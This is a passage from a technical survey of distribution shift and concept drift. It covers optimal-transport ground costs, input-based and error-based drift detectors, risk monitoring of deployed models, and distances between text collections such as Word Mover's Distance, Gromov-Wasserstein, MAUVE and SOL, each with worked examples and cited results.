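The Y|X shift depends on which examples the plan pairs, and the plan depends on the ground cost. Suppose the source contains a pale dog and a dark cat, and the target contains a dark dog and a pale cat. Suppose also that the ground cost is 5 for a change of brightness and 1 for a change of animal, as might happen with a distance between pixels. The optimal plan then pairs the pale dog with the pale cat and the dark cat with the dark dog. Both pairs have different labels, so the Y|X shift is 1, even though every animal is labeled correctly in both datasets. If the two ground costs are swapped, the plan pairs dog with dog and cat with cat, and the Y|X shift is 0.

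Pairing by brightness can also hide a real change in the labels. If someone reverses the target's labels, so that the dark dog has the label "cat", the paired labels all agree. The table gives the Y\|X shift and, in brackets, the bound for a classifier that recognises the animals perfectly and ignores brightness.

| Ground cost | Correct target labels | Reversed target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 5, animal 1 | 1 (bound 2) | 0 (bound 1) |
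| Brightness 1, animal 5 | 0 (bound 0.2) | 1 (bound 1.2) |

The classifier's true error is 0 with the correct labels and 1 with the reversed ones, so the bound holds in all four cases. But under the first cost, the bound is twice as high for the harmless shift as for the disastrous one, and the division into X shift and Y|X shift is backwards.

More data wouldn't settle which division is right. The rule "pale animals are dogs" fits both the source and the reversed target, and someone who believed it would say the labelling hadn't changed. Without shared inputs, any claim about concept shift depends on a judgement about which differences between inputs matter. Embeddings that record content rather than style would make better pairs, but choosing them requires the same judgement.

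A person can at least check the pairs that the plan has matched. *Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport* (2022) proposes using the OTDD's transport plan to find corresponding images in two datasets and ranking the pairs by how much they differ. The method is meant to help people see what has changed, but they could equally use a list of pairs from DataShifts to see that the plan had matched dogs with cats.

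## Concept drift in a stream of data, with and without labels

OTDD and DataShifts need target labels, but the labels for a deployed model's inputs often arrive late or never. A bank, for instance, may not learn for years whether a borrower will default. Many monitoring systems therefore track only the inputs, which are available immediately. Researchers who study data streams call a change in $P(X)$ alone *virtual drift* and a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ *real drift*. These are covariate shift and concept shift, respectively, occurring over time.

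### A Wasserstein drift detector

DataEval, a Python library for checking datasets, includes a typical Wasserstein detector. It treats each feature separately:

1. Store the training data as a reference window.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance from the training data to a validation set drawn from the same distribution. This baseline is the distance to expect without drift.
3. Measure the distance from the training data to the current window of incoming data.
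4. Divide this distance by the baseline, and raise an alarm if the ratio exceeds 1.4 for any feature.

If the baseline is 0.05 and the current distance is 0.09, the ratio is 1.8 and the alarm goes off. The features can be raw values or embedding coordinates.

The default threshold of 1.4 can signal drift when there is none. The documentation's example has 64 features, 200 training points, 100 validation points and 50 current points. Without drift, the ratio would typically be about 1.3 at these sample sizes, because the current window is smaller than the validation set, and at least one of the 64 features would almost always exceed 1.4 by chance. Enlarging all three samples in proportion wouldn't help, because without drift both distances shrink at the same rate.

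### Swapped labels

The detector's main weakness is that it misses any change in the labels that leaves the distribution of inputs the same, and a better threshold can't fix this. Suppose the inputs $-1$ and $1$ occur equally often and have labels 0 and 1, respectively. A model that predicts 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs is always right. If the labels then swap, the model is always wrong, but the distribution of inputs hasn't changed.

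Let $T(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be any statistic computed from a window of inputs, and let a detector raise an alarm whenever $T>c$. The windows have the same distribution before and after the swap, so $T$ does too, and the probability of an alarm does not change. If the detector raises a false alarm in 5% of windows before the swap, it will raise an alarm in 5% of windows after it.

More generally, if windows of inputs have distribution $P_X^n$ before a change and $Q_X^n$ after it, then

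$$\Pr(\text{alarm after})-\Pr(\text{alarm before})\le \mathrm{TV}(P_X^n,Q_X^n),$$

by the definition of total variation, since an alarm is an event. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a result of this kind for models that rank shares and forecast their own errors. If only the concept changes, no combination of those forecasts detects it better than chance.

*Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024), a benchmark of image datasets that change in steps, includes a similar swap. It uses photographs from ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, and replaces each label $y$ with $9-y$. Every class gets a new label, so a classifier that was perfect before the swap would be wrong about every image after it. The swap does not change the images, and because the classes are equally common, it does not change the proportions of the labels either.

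Another of their steps adds 30 to the red value of every pixel. This moves each 32-by-32 image by $30\times32=960$ in pixel space, so the $W_2$ distance between the old and new images is 960. The distance is zero for the label flip. A detector based on this distance would respond strongly to the red tint but miss the label flip, even though the flip makes every answer wrong.

Ji and colleagues use $W_2$ to measure covariate shift and conditional shift separately, where conditional shift is a change in $P(X\mid Y)$. The label flip is a conditional shift, because the images now labelled 9 used to be labelled 0. Comparing the images with a given label before and after the flip would reveal it, but this requires the labels.

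### When input monitoring works

Input monitoring can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the inputs in the first example move from $-1$ and $1$ to $-100$ and $100$ and keep their labels, $W_1$ is 99 and the model is still always right.

The best argument for monitoring inputs is that concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs. A hidden confounder of the kind Reddy and colleagues describe can cause both at once. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore aims to detect only covariate shift and mixtures of covariate shift and concept drift. In a mixture, though, the alarm shows only that the inputs have changed.

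*Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) tested input monitoring on eight years of Amazon reviews and a recommendation system. Measures based on distances between individual embedding vectors gave a warning an average of 87 days before performance dropped. Measures that compare whole distributions, such as Wasserstein distance and MMD, often reacted late but raised fewer false alarms.

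### Maximum concept discrepancy

Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024), in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, learn the distance from the stream itself. For consecutive windows with distributions $P$ and $Q$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MCD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f}\bigl\|\mathbb{E}_P[f(X)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f(X)]\bigr\|_2,$$

where $f$ ranges over functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, this is exactly $L$ times $W_1$. In practice, $f$ is a neural network, so the measure picks up only the differences that the network has learned to represent.

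Wan and colleagues train the network to give similar average outputs for two samples from the same window, and different ones for samples from distant windows or samples with added noise. They also use the distances between samples from the same window to set the alarm threshold. The method uses no labels and, despite its name, targets only changes in $P(X)$, so it cannot detect swapped labels.

They tested it on 11 streams and scored it by F1, which penalises both missed drifts and false alarms. On a sudden change in simulated data, it scored 1.00 and the next best method scored 0.48. On a slow, incremental change, it scored 0.44 and ordinary MMD scored 0.71. The real streams were harder. It scored 0.59 on mosquito sensors exposed to sudden temperature changes, against 0.53 for the best alternatives, and 0.23 on brain recordings, against 0.64 for MMD with a learned kernel.

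### Monitoring the model's errors

A direct way to detect swapped labels is to obtain some labels and count mistakes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only when the model gets substantially worse. Their method calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on the model's original average loss and a lower bound $L_t$ on its average loss over all $t$ steps since deployment. It raises an alarm when

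$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the deterioration that the user will tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability, so checking it every day does not accumulate false alarms.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by having a second model label the remaining data. In the simplest version, the estimated loss is

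$$\hat R=\underbrace{\text{loss on unlabelled data}}_{\text{using model-made labels}}+\underbrace{\text{true loss}-\text{loss with model-made labels}}_{\text{on the labelled data}}.$$

Suppose the error rate measured against the model-made labels is 10% on the unlabelled data and 8% on the labelled data, where the true rate is 20%. The estimate is then $10+20-8=22\%$. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. If the labels swap and both models still follow the old rule, the error rate measured against the model-made labels is zero and the correction adds the full 100%, so all the information comes from the true labels.

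In their experiments, each step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. The table gives the approximate steps at which the alarms went off.

| Task | Loss passes the limit | Combined monitor | Labelled data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm in the test with photographs. The combined monitor saved some time, but it still took at least 160 steps to raise an alarm after the limit was passed. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

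Part of the delay comes from averaging the error over the model's whole history. If a perfect model becomes always wrong after 1,000 steps, its average error takes another 53 steps to pass 5%. After 10,000 perfect steps, it takes 527. The method therefore suits gradual, lasting deterioration better than a sudden swap after a model has been running for a long time.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect harmful shifts without labels from production. This can work if the errors can be detected from the inputs, but the alarm depends only on the inputs, so it cannot detect a pure swap.

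### Comparing the best models from different periods

Another option is to fit one model to each period and one model to all periods together. If the separate models do better on average, the right answers may have changed. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, formalise this as a gap in loss:

$$\min_h L(h)-\mathbb{E}_T\Bigl[\min_h L_T(h)\Bigr],$$

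where $L_T$ is the loss in period $T$ and $L$ the loss over all periods. With swapped labels and squared error, each separate model has a loss of 0. The best joint model always predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25. Hinder and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, squared error and a sufficiently flexible class of models, the gap is positive exactly when $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed.

With simpler models, the gap can be wrong in both directions. Take models that predict 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, and let the inputs be 0, 1, 2 and 3:

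- The labels change from 1, 0, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 0, 1. Half the inputs have new labels, but "always 1" is a best model in both periods, with 25% errors each time. The gap is zero, and a monitor of that model's error rate would see no change either.
- The labels are always 0, 1, 0, 1, but the first period contains only inputs 0 and 1, and the second only 2 and 3. A separate threshold fits each period perfectly, but no single threshold fits both. The gap is positive, although no label has changed.

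Hinder and colleagues prove that the first kind of failure can affect any class of classifiers with limited complexity, and that the second can affect nearly all such classes. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (2022) adds that covariate shift alone can change the best linear regression but not the best decision tree. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) describes a case where data points move without changing a fitted classifier's error, so error-based detectors miss the chance to improve the classifier by retraining it.

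Hinder and colleagues show that even with labels, no detector can reliably identify every change in $P(Y\mid X)$, although some detectors can find any change in the inputs, or in inputs and labels together, given enough data. Continuous inputs rarely repeat exactly, so a detector has to compare labels at nearby inputs and assume that the right answer changes smoothly between them.

The experiments used streams in which one change was a concept drift and others were covariate shifts. Performance depended heavily on the data. One error-based detector had an F1 score of 0.99 on simple logical rules, 0.13 on forest data and 0.00 on a simulated stream called SEA. ShapeDD, a detector for any change in the data, was more consistent, with scores between 0.29 and 0.49 on the streams in the main comparison. It raised alarms at many of the covariate shifts, which lowered its score.

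### Separating the two kinds of drift

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, proposes a statistic for each kind of drift. Let $Z$ record whether an example came from the reference window or the current one. The information that an example gives about its window splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;X,Y)=I(Z;X)+I(Z;Y\mid X).$$

The first part measures covariate shift. The second measures concept shift and is zero if $P(Y\mid X)$ has not changed. To estimate them, Oda trains one classifier to predict the window from the input and another to predict it from the input and the label. The concept-shift part is the reduction in log loss from adding the label. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses a similar test.

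With windows of equal size, the two parts add up to at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In the example with swapped labels, the input alone gives no information about the window, but the input and label together identify it, so the covariate part is 0 and the concept part is 0.69. If the windows have no inputs in common, the input alone identifies the window, so the concept part is 0 even if the labels have changed. Oda's monitor then reports that the windows are incomparable, which avoids the problem that Chen and Xia found in definitions of concept shift. DISDE also separates the two kinds of shift, but it does so by dividing up one model's rise in loss.

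Oda tested the monitor on simulated streams of 20,000 examples. Two types of stream had concept drift halfway through, one had a covariate shift and one had no change. In the table, ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley track errors, and D3 tests whether the two windows' inputs can be told apart.

| Detector | Runs with false alarms | Drifts missed | Delay when detected (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of those on SEA | 56–5,320 |
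| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 (inputs only) | 0% | all concept drifts | 1,000 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda's monitor also identified the type of drift correctly every time, but the streams were simple, and with only 40 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The error-based detectors also raised alarms on the covariate stream, where the labelling rule had not changed. Another monitor, WATCH, which Oda reimplemented, detected strong drifts much faster, within 34 to 51 examples on one stream, but missed most of the weaker ones.

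The concept part needs labels for both windows. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 examples, the monitor detected concept drift 1,000 examples later, while its detection of covariate shift did not change. On recordings of insects at changing temperatures, the monitor found both kinds of drift at every documented change. This helps explain why a detector that uses only inputs can do reasonably well on such data.

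### Wasserstein distances between prediction errors

Oda's statistics do not take into account how far apart inputs or labels are. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Wasserstein distance but applies it to the size of a model's errors. *Conformal prediction* turns a single prediction into a range that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It measures the errors $|h(x)-y|$ of a model $h$ on labelled calibration data and finds the value $\tau$ that 90% of them do not exceed. The range for a new input is $h(x)\pm\tau$.

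After a shift, the range may contain the right answer more or less often than intended. Let $P_V$ and $Q_V$ be the distributions of the errors before and after. Xu and colleagues show that

$$\text{coverage gap}\le\sqrt{2L\,W_1(P_V,Q_V)},$$

where $L$ is the highest density of the calibration errors. The errors are single numbers, so this distance avoids the sampling problems of high-dimensional transport. The bound can be loose, however. If the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all grow by 0.02, the gap at 90% coverage is 2 percentage points, but the bound is 20.

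To split the distance, Xu and colleagues consider the errors that the model would make on the new inputs if the old labelling rule still applied. Call their distribution $Q_V^{\text{old}}$. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(P_V,Q_V)\le\underbrace{W_1(P_V,Q_V^{\text{old}})}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{W_1(Q_V^{\text{old}},Q_V)}_{\text{concept shift}}.$$

In the example with swapped labels, every error would be 0 under the old rule and is 1 under the new one, so the covariate part is 0 and the concept part is 1, as they should be.

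They also bound the concept part by a constant times the distance between the overall distributions of labels under the two rules. This comparison fails here because both rules give half the inputs a 0 and half a 1, which makes the distance zero. The constant is infinite in this case, so the bound is useless.

Their training method reduces the covariate part by reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new inputs. It reduces the concept part by penalizing differences between the errors on several known source distributions during training. It needs labels from each source but none from the target, because it assumes the target is an unknown mixture of the sources. It does not protect against a labelling rule that none of the sources contains.

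On six datasets about aircraft noise, traffic and epidemics, the method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2% across target levels from 10% to 90%. Its ranges were on average 37% smaller than those of a method that prepares for the worst mixture, though wider than those of ordinary conformal prediction. The Wasserstein distance between errors tracked the coverage gap with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, and tracked it more closely than total variation did on five of the six datasets. Reweighting alone made coverage worse on one of the traffic datasets.

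### Acting on an alarm

Knowing the type of drift can reduce the number of labels needed. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a concept drift raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one stream and from 86.7% to 91.7% on the other. After the covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

Even correct drift detection doesn't always improve a model. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, simulated 2,000 streams, each with one sudden concept drift. Their models learned continuously and restarted from scratch after each alarm. Restarting clearly helped when the labels flipped. When the drift was mild, models that never restarted often did as well or better, because they kept earlier learning that was still useful. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of data,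 model and detector.

Vaquet and Hinder also report that in an earlier study of real datasets, covariate shift and concept drift each raised the loss only marginally, and concept drift was no more harmful. Swapped labels are therefore an extreme case. They prove that input monitoring can miss concept drift, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

Ji and colleagues compared 16 ways of using old data when only 4,000 labelled images were available from the final period. Training on all the earlier data and then adjusting the model to the final period tended to work well, and methods that also used the order of the periods did no better. Which layers to adjust depends on the type of shift. For a shift such as a red tint, it is usually best to adjust the early layers, while for flipped labels, adjusting the last layer is usually enough.

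## Shift in text, where inputs have no natural coordinates

Adding 30 to the red value of every pixel moves a photograph by a definite distance, because pixels are numbers. Sentences are sequences of words, with no obvious way to subtract one from another. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOL*, a paper on comparing collections of text, that such sequences have no natural ground metric that reflects meaning. Computing a Wasserstein distance between two sets of texts therefore requires building a ground cost first.

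### Fever and no fever

Consider three sentences from a hospital's notes:

- The patient has a fever.
- The patient has no fever.
- The patient is afebrile.

"The patient has no fever" and "The patient is afebrile" mean the same thing, and "The patient has a fever" means the opposite. A simple cost for moving between sentences is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Changing "has no fever" to "has a fever" takes one replacement, while changing it to "is afebrile" takes two replacements and a deletion. With this cost, $W_1$ is 1 if every note changes from "has no fever" to "has a fever", but 3 if the doctors merely start writing "is afebrile" instead.

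Embeddings can recognise that "afebrile" is related to "fever", but they often handle negation badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar vectors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose text embeddings fail a simple test in which a sentence should be much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same fault in two models that embed sounds and their descriptions together. Both placed a description containing a negation slightly closer to the same description without the negation than to a true paraphrase. One remedy is extra training on sentences written to teach the difference, which *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* generates with a language model.

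### Three measures instead of one

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single distance with three measures, each comparing one new text $x$ with the training set.

*Vocabulary drift* measures how unusual the text's content words are. These are mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, without very common words such as "is". If $C(x)$ is the set of content words in $x$ and $p(w)$ is the share of the training set's content words that are $w$, then

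$$\text{vocabulary drift}=-\frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{w\in C(x)}\log p(w).$$

*Structural drift* measures how unusual the grammar is. Each word is replaced by its part of speech $t_i$, and a model trained on the training set's sequences predicts each part of speech from the four before it:

$$\text{structural drift}=-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i\mid t_{i-4},\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

*Semantic drift*, as Chang and colleagues define it, covers any difference in meaning, but they measure only one kind: a word that keeps its spelling and changes its sense, such as "sick" used to mean "very cool". For each content word, they take the average cosine distance $\mathrm{LSC}(w)$ between the word's embedding in $x$ and its embeddings in the training set. The embeddings come from the language model RoBERTa and depend on the surrounding words. Then

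$$\text{semantic drift}=\frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{w\in C(x)}\mathrm{LSC}(w).$$

Suppose that "patient" makes up 1% of the content words in the training notes, "fever" 0.1% and "afebrile" 0.001%. Both sentences with "fever" then have a vocabulary drift of 5.8, and the one with "afebrile" has 8.1. The two fever sentences also have the same structural drift, because "a" and "no" are both determiners. Only semantic drift can distinguish them, and only if RoBERTa gives "fever" or "patient" a different vector when "no" is nearby. Chang and colleagues intended vocabulary drift to respond to word choice regardless of meaning, as it does for "afebrile", because models are often sensitive to wording.

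### How well the three measures predict accuracy

Chang and colleagues tested the measures on two tasks. In the first, a model classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the shift is between 43 product categories or between the years 2001 and 2015. The second uses MultiNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its texts range from government documents to telephone conversations, with five domains for training and ten for evaluation.

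They trained a RoBERTa model on each training domain, then fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the drift measures whether the model will get a given text right. They fitted it using labelled texts from the training domain only. The average of its predicted probabilities over a new dataset predicts the model's accuracy on that dataset.

The table shows the results on new domains. "Ranking" is the chance that the regression rates a random text the model gets right above a random one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. "Error" is the typical error in predicted accuracy, as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy doesn't change.

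| Measure | Categories: ranking | Categories: error | Years: ranking | Years: error | MultiNLI: ranking | MultiNLI: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (cross-entropy) | 0.55 | 71% | 0.56 | 97% | 0.51 | 97% |
| Embedding distance before training on the task | 0.56 | 94% | 0.56 | 92% | 0.51 | 108% |
| Three drift measures together | 0.60 | 52% | 0.60 | 85% | 0.53 | 81% |
| Embedding distance after training on the task | 0.82 | 82% | 0.83 | 237% | 0.68 | 142% |

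Of these methods, the three measures together predicted a dataset's accuracy best, but they were barely better than guessing at identifying individual mistakes. Embeddings from the trained model were much better at ranking texts, probably because they reflect how confidently the model separates the classes. However, for two of the three shifts, their predictions of overall accuracy were worse than assuming no change. For example, when a MultiNLI model moved from telephone conversations to fiction, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. The prediction from the three measures was off by 0.9 points, and the one from the trained embeddings was off by 7.2.

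All of these shifts were mild. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 point between product categories, 0.2 points between years and 1.8 points on MultiNLI, though it often rose in individual cases. Predicting no change was therefore off by only about 1.5, 0.6 and 3.4 points. The 237% in the table is an error of about 1.4 points. The experiments show that the measures improve on small errors, but they do not show whether the measures would predict a collapse in accuracy.

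Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried to rank 15 cities or product categories by a classifier's accuracy. Language models that predicted which texts the classifier would get wrong did better than a baseline called "semantic drift". This baseline compares label names and ignores the input texts, so it is different from Chang and colleagues' measure. Rammouz and colleagues found that rankings are more reliable when accuracy differs more between domains, which suggests that the small differences in accuracy in the 2023 study made it a hard test.

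### Word Mover's Distance

A transport distance between two documents can be built from distances between their words. Let $D_i$ be the share of the first document's words that are $w_i$, and $D'_j$ the share of the second's that are $w'_j$. *Word Mover's Distance* is the least cost of turning one set of words into the other:

$$\mathrm{WMD}(D,D')=\min_{T\ge0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c(w_i,w'_j)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_jT_{ij}=D_i,\;\;\sum_iT_{ij}=D'_j.$$

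Kusner and colleagues defined the Word Mover's Distance, according to *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants* (2019). Its cost $c$ between two words is the distance between their embeddings, which must be supplied, usually by a network such as word2vec. Because related words have similar embeddings, two documents on the same topic can be close even if they share no words, as *Linear-Complexity Relaxed Word Mover's Distance with GPU Acceleration* (2017) explains.

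The distance reflects a text's topic better than what the text asserts. "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" differ in one word out of five, so the distance between them is a fifth of the distance from "a" to "no". People often delete very common words before comparing documents, which removes both "a" and "no" and makes the distance zero. Word order also doesn't affect the distance. *Moving Other Way* (2022) describes each document as a bag of words, so "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" are at distance zero.

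Labels can improve the transport costs. *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Document Representation* (2019) describes a supervised version from 2016 that adjusts the embeddings to bring documents of the same class together and push different classes apart. With "fever" and "no fever" as the classes, this could raise the cost of adding or removing "no", if the user keeps the word. The adjusted embeddings would suit that task but might not suit any other.

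### Costs from a tree

If the data fall into a hierarchy of classes, the hierarchy can supply the cost. In a *tree metric*, the distance between two classes is the total length of the branches on the path between them. Let $w_e$ be the length of branch $e$, and let $\mu(e)$ and $\nu(e)$ be the probabilities that the two distributions give to everything below it. Then

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\sum_e w_e\,|\mu(e)-\nu(e)|,$$

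as *SEAL* (2023), a paper on learning with hierarchies of labels, sets out. The formula needs no search for the best plan. If 30% of the source lies below a branch and only 20% of the target does, 10% has to leave by that branch, and no plan can avoid it.

Suppose a hospital sorts its notes into a tree with two categories, infections (flu and pneumonia) and injuries (fractures and burns), and every branch has length 1. If 10% of the notes change from flu to pneumonia, two branches each carry 0.1, so the distance is 0.2. If they change from flu to fractures, the path has four branches and the distance is 0.4. Neither number depends on the notes' word order or the doctors' writing style.

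The tree preserves the distinctions its designer builds into it. If all the classes hang directly from the root on branches of length ½, any two classes are a distance of 1 apart and the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, a case that *An Empirical Study of Self-supervised Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2023) discusses. A developer who cares most about fever could split the notes by fever at the top of the tree and use long branches there. The notes still have to be classified, though, and a classifier that misses a "no" will put the note in the wrong class.

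One can also build the tree from data. *Joint Hierarchical Representation Learning of Samples and Features via Informed Tree-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) points out that the time to compute a tree-Wasserstein distance grows only in proportion to the number of leaves, but that most methods build the tree to approximate Euclidean distances. Such a tree speeds up the calculation but keeps the faults of Euclidean distances. *Fast unsupervised ground metric learning with tree-Wasserstein distance* (2024) instead learns the tree metric from the data without labels.

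### Comparing spaces that share no coordinates

Two networks trained separately, perhaps on different languages, may produce vectors of different lengths, and then there is no distance at all from a point in one space to a point in the other. The *Gromov-Wasserstein distance* uses only distances within each space. If $D_{i\ell}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $\ell$ in the first space, and $D'_{jk}$ the distance between $j$ and $k$ in the second, its square is

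$$\mathrm{GW}^2=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,\ell}\sum_{j,k}L(D_{i\ell},D'_{jk})\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{\ell k}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a coupling of the two sets of points, and $L$ penalizes the difference between two distances, for example by squaring it. A good coupling matches points that are close together in one space to points that are close together in the other. *Structure-Preserving Multi-View Embedding Using Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026) gives this formula and notes that the spaces needn't have the same dimension or features. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) traces the idea to work by Sturm in 2006 and Mémoli in 2007 and 2011.

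The user no longer needs a cost function between the spaces, but must still supply or learn the distances within each. The calculation is also harder than for ordinary transport, because the formula multiplies the plan by itself and a search can get stuck at a plan that isn't optimal.

Ignoring coordinates also means ignoring what the points stand for. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) treats invariance to rotating or shifting a space as an advantage over ordinary transport for tasks such as matching shapes. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) likewise describes the comparison as independent of labels. For distribution shift, this can be a serious fault. Suppose 70% of a ward's notes say "fever" and 30% say "no fever", and the proportions then reverse. If the distance between the two statements is 1, $W_1$ is 0.4. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance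 is zero, because matching "fever" with "no fever" preserves every distance and every proportion.

### Distances for language models

The most popular score for comparing generated text with human text is MAUVE. It embeds each text as one vector, clusters the vectors from both sets, and uses Kullback-Leibler divergences to compare how often texts from each set fall into each cluster. Scores range from near 0 for very different sets to near 1 for similar ones. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score depends on the numbers of texts and clusters. A common version that uses the vector at a text's last word also did not detect random words at the beginning.

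Their own distance, SOL, keeps a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) and never averages them:

1. Run each text through a fixed language model and collect its internal vectors, one for each token. Each text becomes a cloud of points.
2. Project every cloud onto a random direction and sort the resulting numbers.
3. Reduce each sorted list to a single number with a second random projection.
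4. Compute the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two sets of numbers, and average over many random choices.

SOL compares sets of texts by representing each text as a cloud of vectors from a language model. Comparing these sets exactly would require solving one transport problem inside another, as in OTDD, so SOL uses projections that reduce both problems to sorting. Unlike the word vectors in Word Mover's Distance, its vectors depend on context, so word order can matter. SOL detected random words that MAUVE missed and agreed better with human rankings of generated text. Kornhardt and colleagues prove that SOL is zero only for identical distributions if the language model never represents two different texts identically. Changing "fever" to "no fever" would then produce a positive distance, but the proof doesn't guarantee a large one.

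### Do these distances track lost performance?

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, report some of the best evidence that embedding distances can track a model's loss of accuracy. They took passages from six question-answering datasets, found later versions in Wikipedia's edit histories, and kept those that still contained the answer. They then measured each version's embedding similarity to the article in a model's training data. Across eight language models, accuracy generally fell as similarity fell, with an average correlation of 0.68. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edited passages were still answerable.

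One model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.1% for the most similar passages to 12.5% for the least similar. Accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from guessing because Wu and colleagues had removed the questions that the model answered correctly without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answer would get every remaining question wrong. The correlations are between averages over groups of passages, so similarity probably predicts success on a single passage less well.

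Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied real requests to chatbots. They trained 81 language models on requests from particular periods, groups of users or places, and tested them on requests from others, for 192 shifts in all. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on data from the new setting.

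| Shift | MAUVE (lower means more shift) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of the same requests had a MAUVE of 0.96. As the gap between training and testing grew, both the measured shift and the share of comparisons lost tended to rise. But changing the group of users produced a smaller measured shift than changing the period, yet about twice as many losses. The design may explain part of this contrast. In the tests over time, the two competing models both learned from the earlier months, while in the other tests they learned from entirely different groups or places. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the new requests, hardly distinguished the real shifts from random samples.

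Detectors of machine-written text can fail when a new language model comes out. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, found that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's texts as written by AI or with its help, though it was nearly perfect on older models. But detectors don't necessarily lose more performance on text that is farther from what they were trained on. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took five detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on answers from five other models. The $W_2$ distance from ChatGPT's embeddings had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the loss of performance on one dataset and −0.32 on the other, so detectors tended to lose less on more distant text. The correlations for Kullback-Leibler divergence were −0.30 and −0.44.

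Only the last of these four correlations was statistically significant, and its significance overstates the evidence because the 25 pairs of detector and model on each dataset share just five distances, one for each model. Still, a distance could plausibly fail here because detectors have trouble when machine-written text moves towards human text, and a distance from ChatGPT doesn't measure the direction of the move.

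Other results suggest that distances work best within one family of shifts, as they did for images. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested how much a language model gains from seeing specialised data early in training, and whether the gain depends on how far those data are from a general corpus. When only the amount of overlap with Japanese text varied, every measure tested had a correlation with the gain above 0.85 in absolute value. But word-sequence frequencies, MAUVE and a classifier test gave different answers about which of three subjects (music, chemistry and mathematical proofs) was closest to the general corpus. Only the loss of a model already trained on each subject ranked the three correctly, and measuring that loss requires training the model first.

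The choice of embedding matters too. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) found that embedding similarity between African languages had an average correlation with successful transfer of 0.37 to 0.39 for two language models, but only 0.22 for a third. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), no automatic similarity score had a correlation above 0.31 with people's judgements of how far models' answers had drifted, and greater similarity tended to go with worse ratings.

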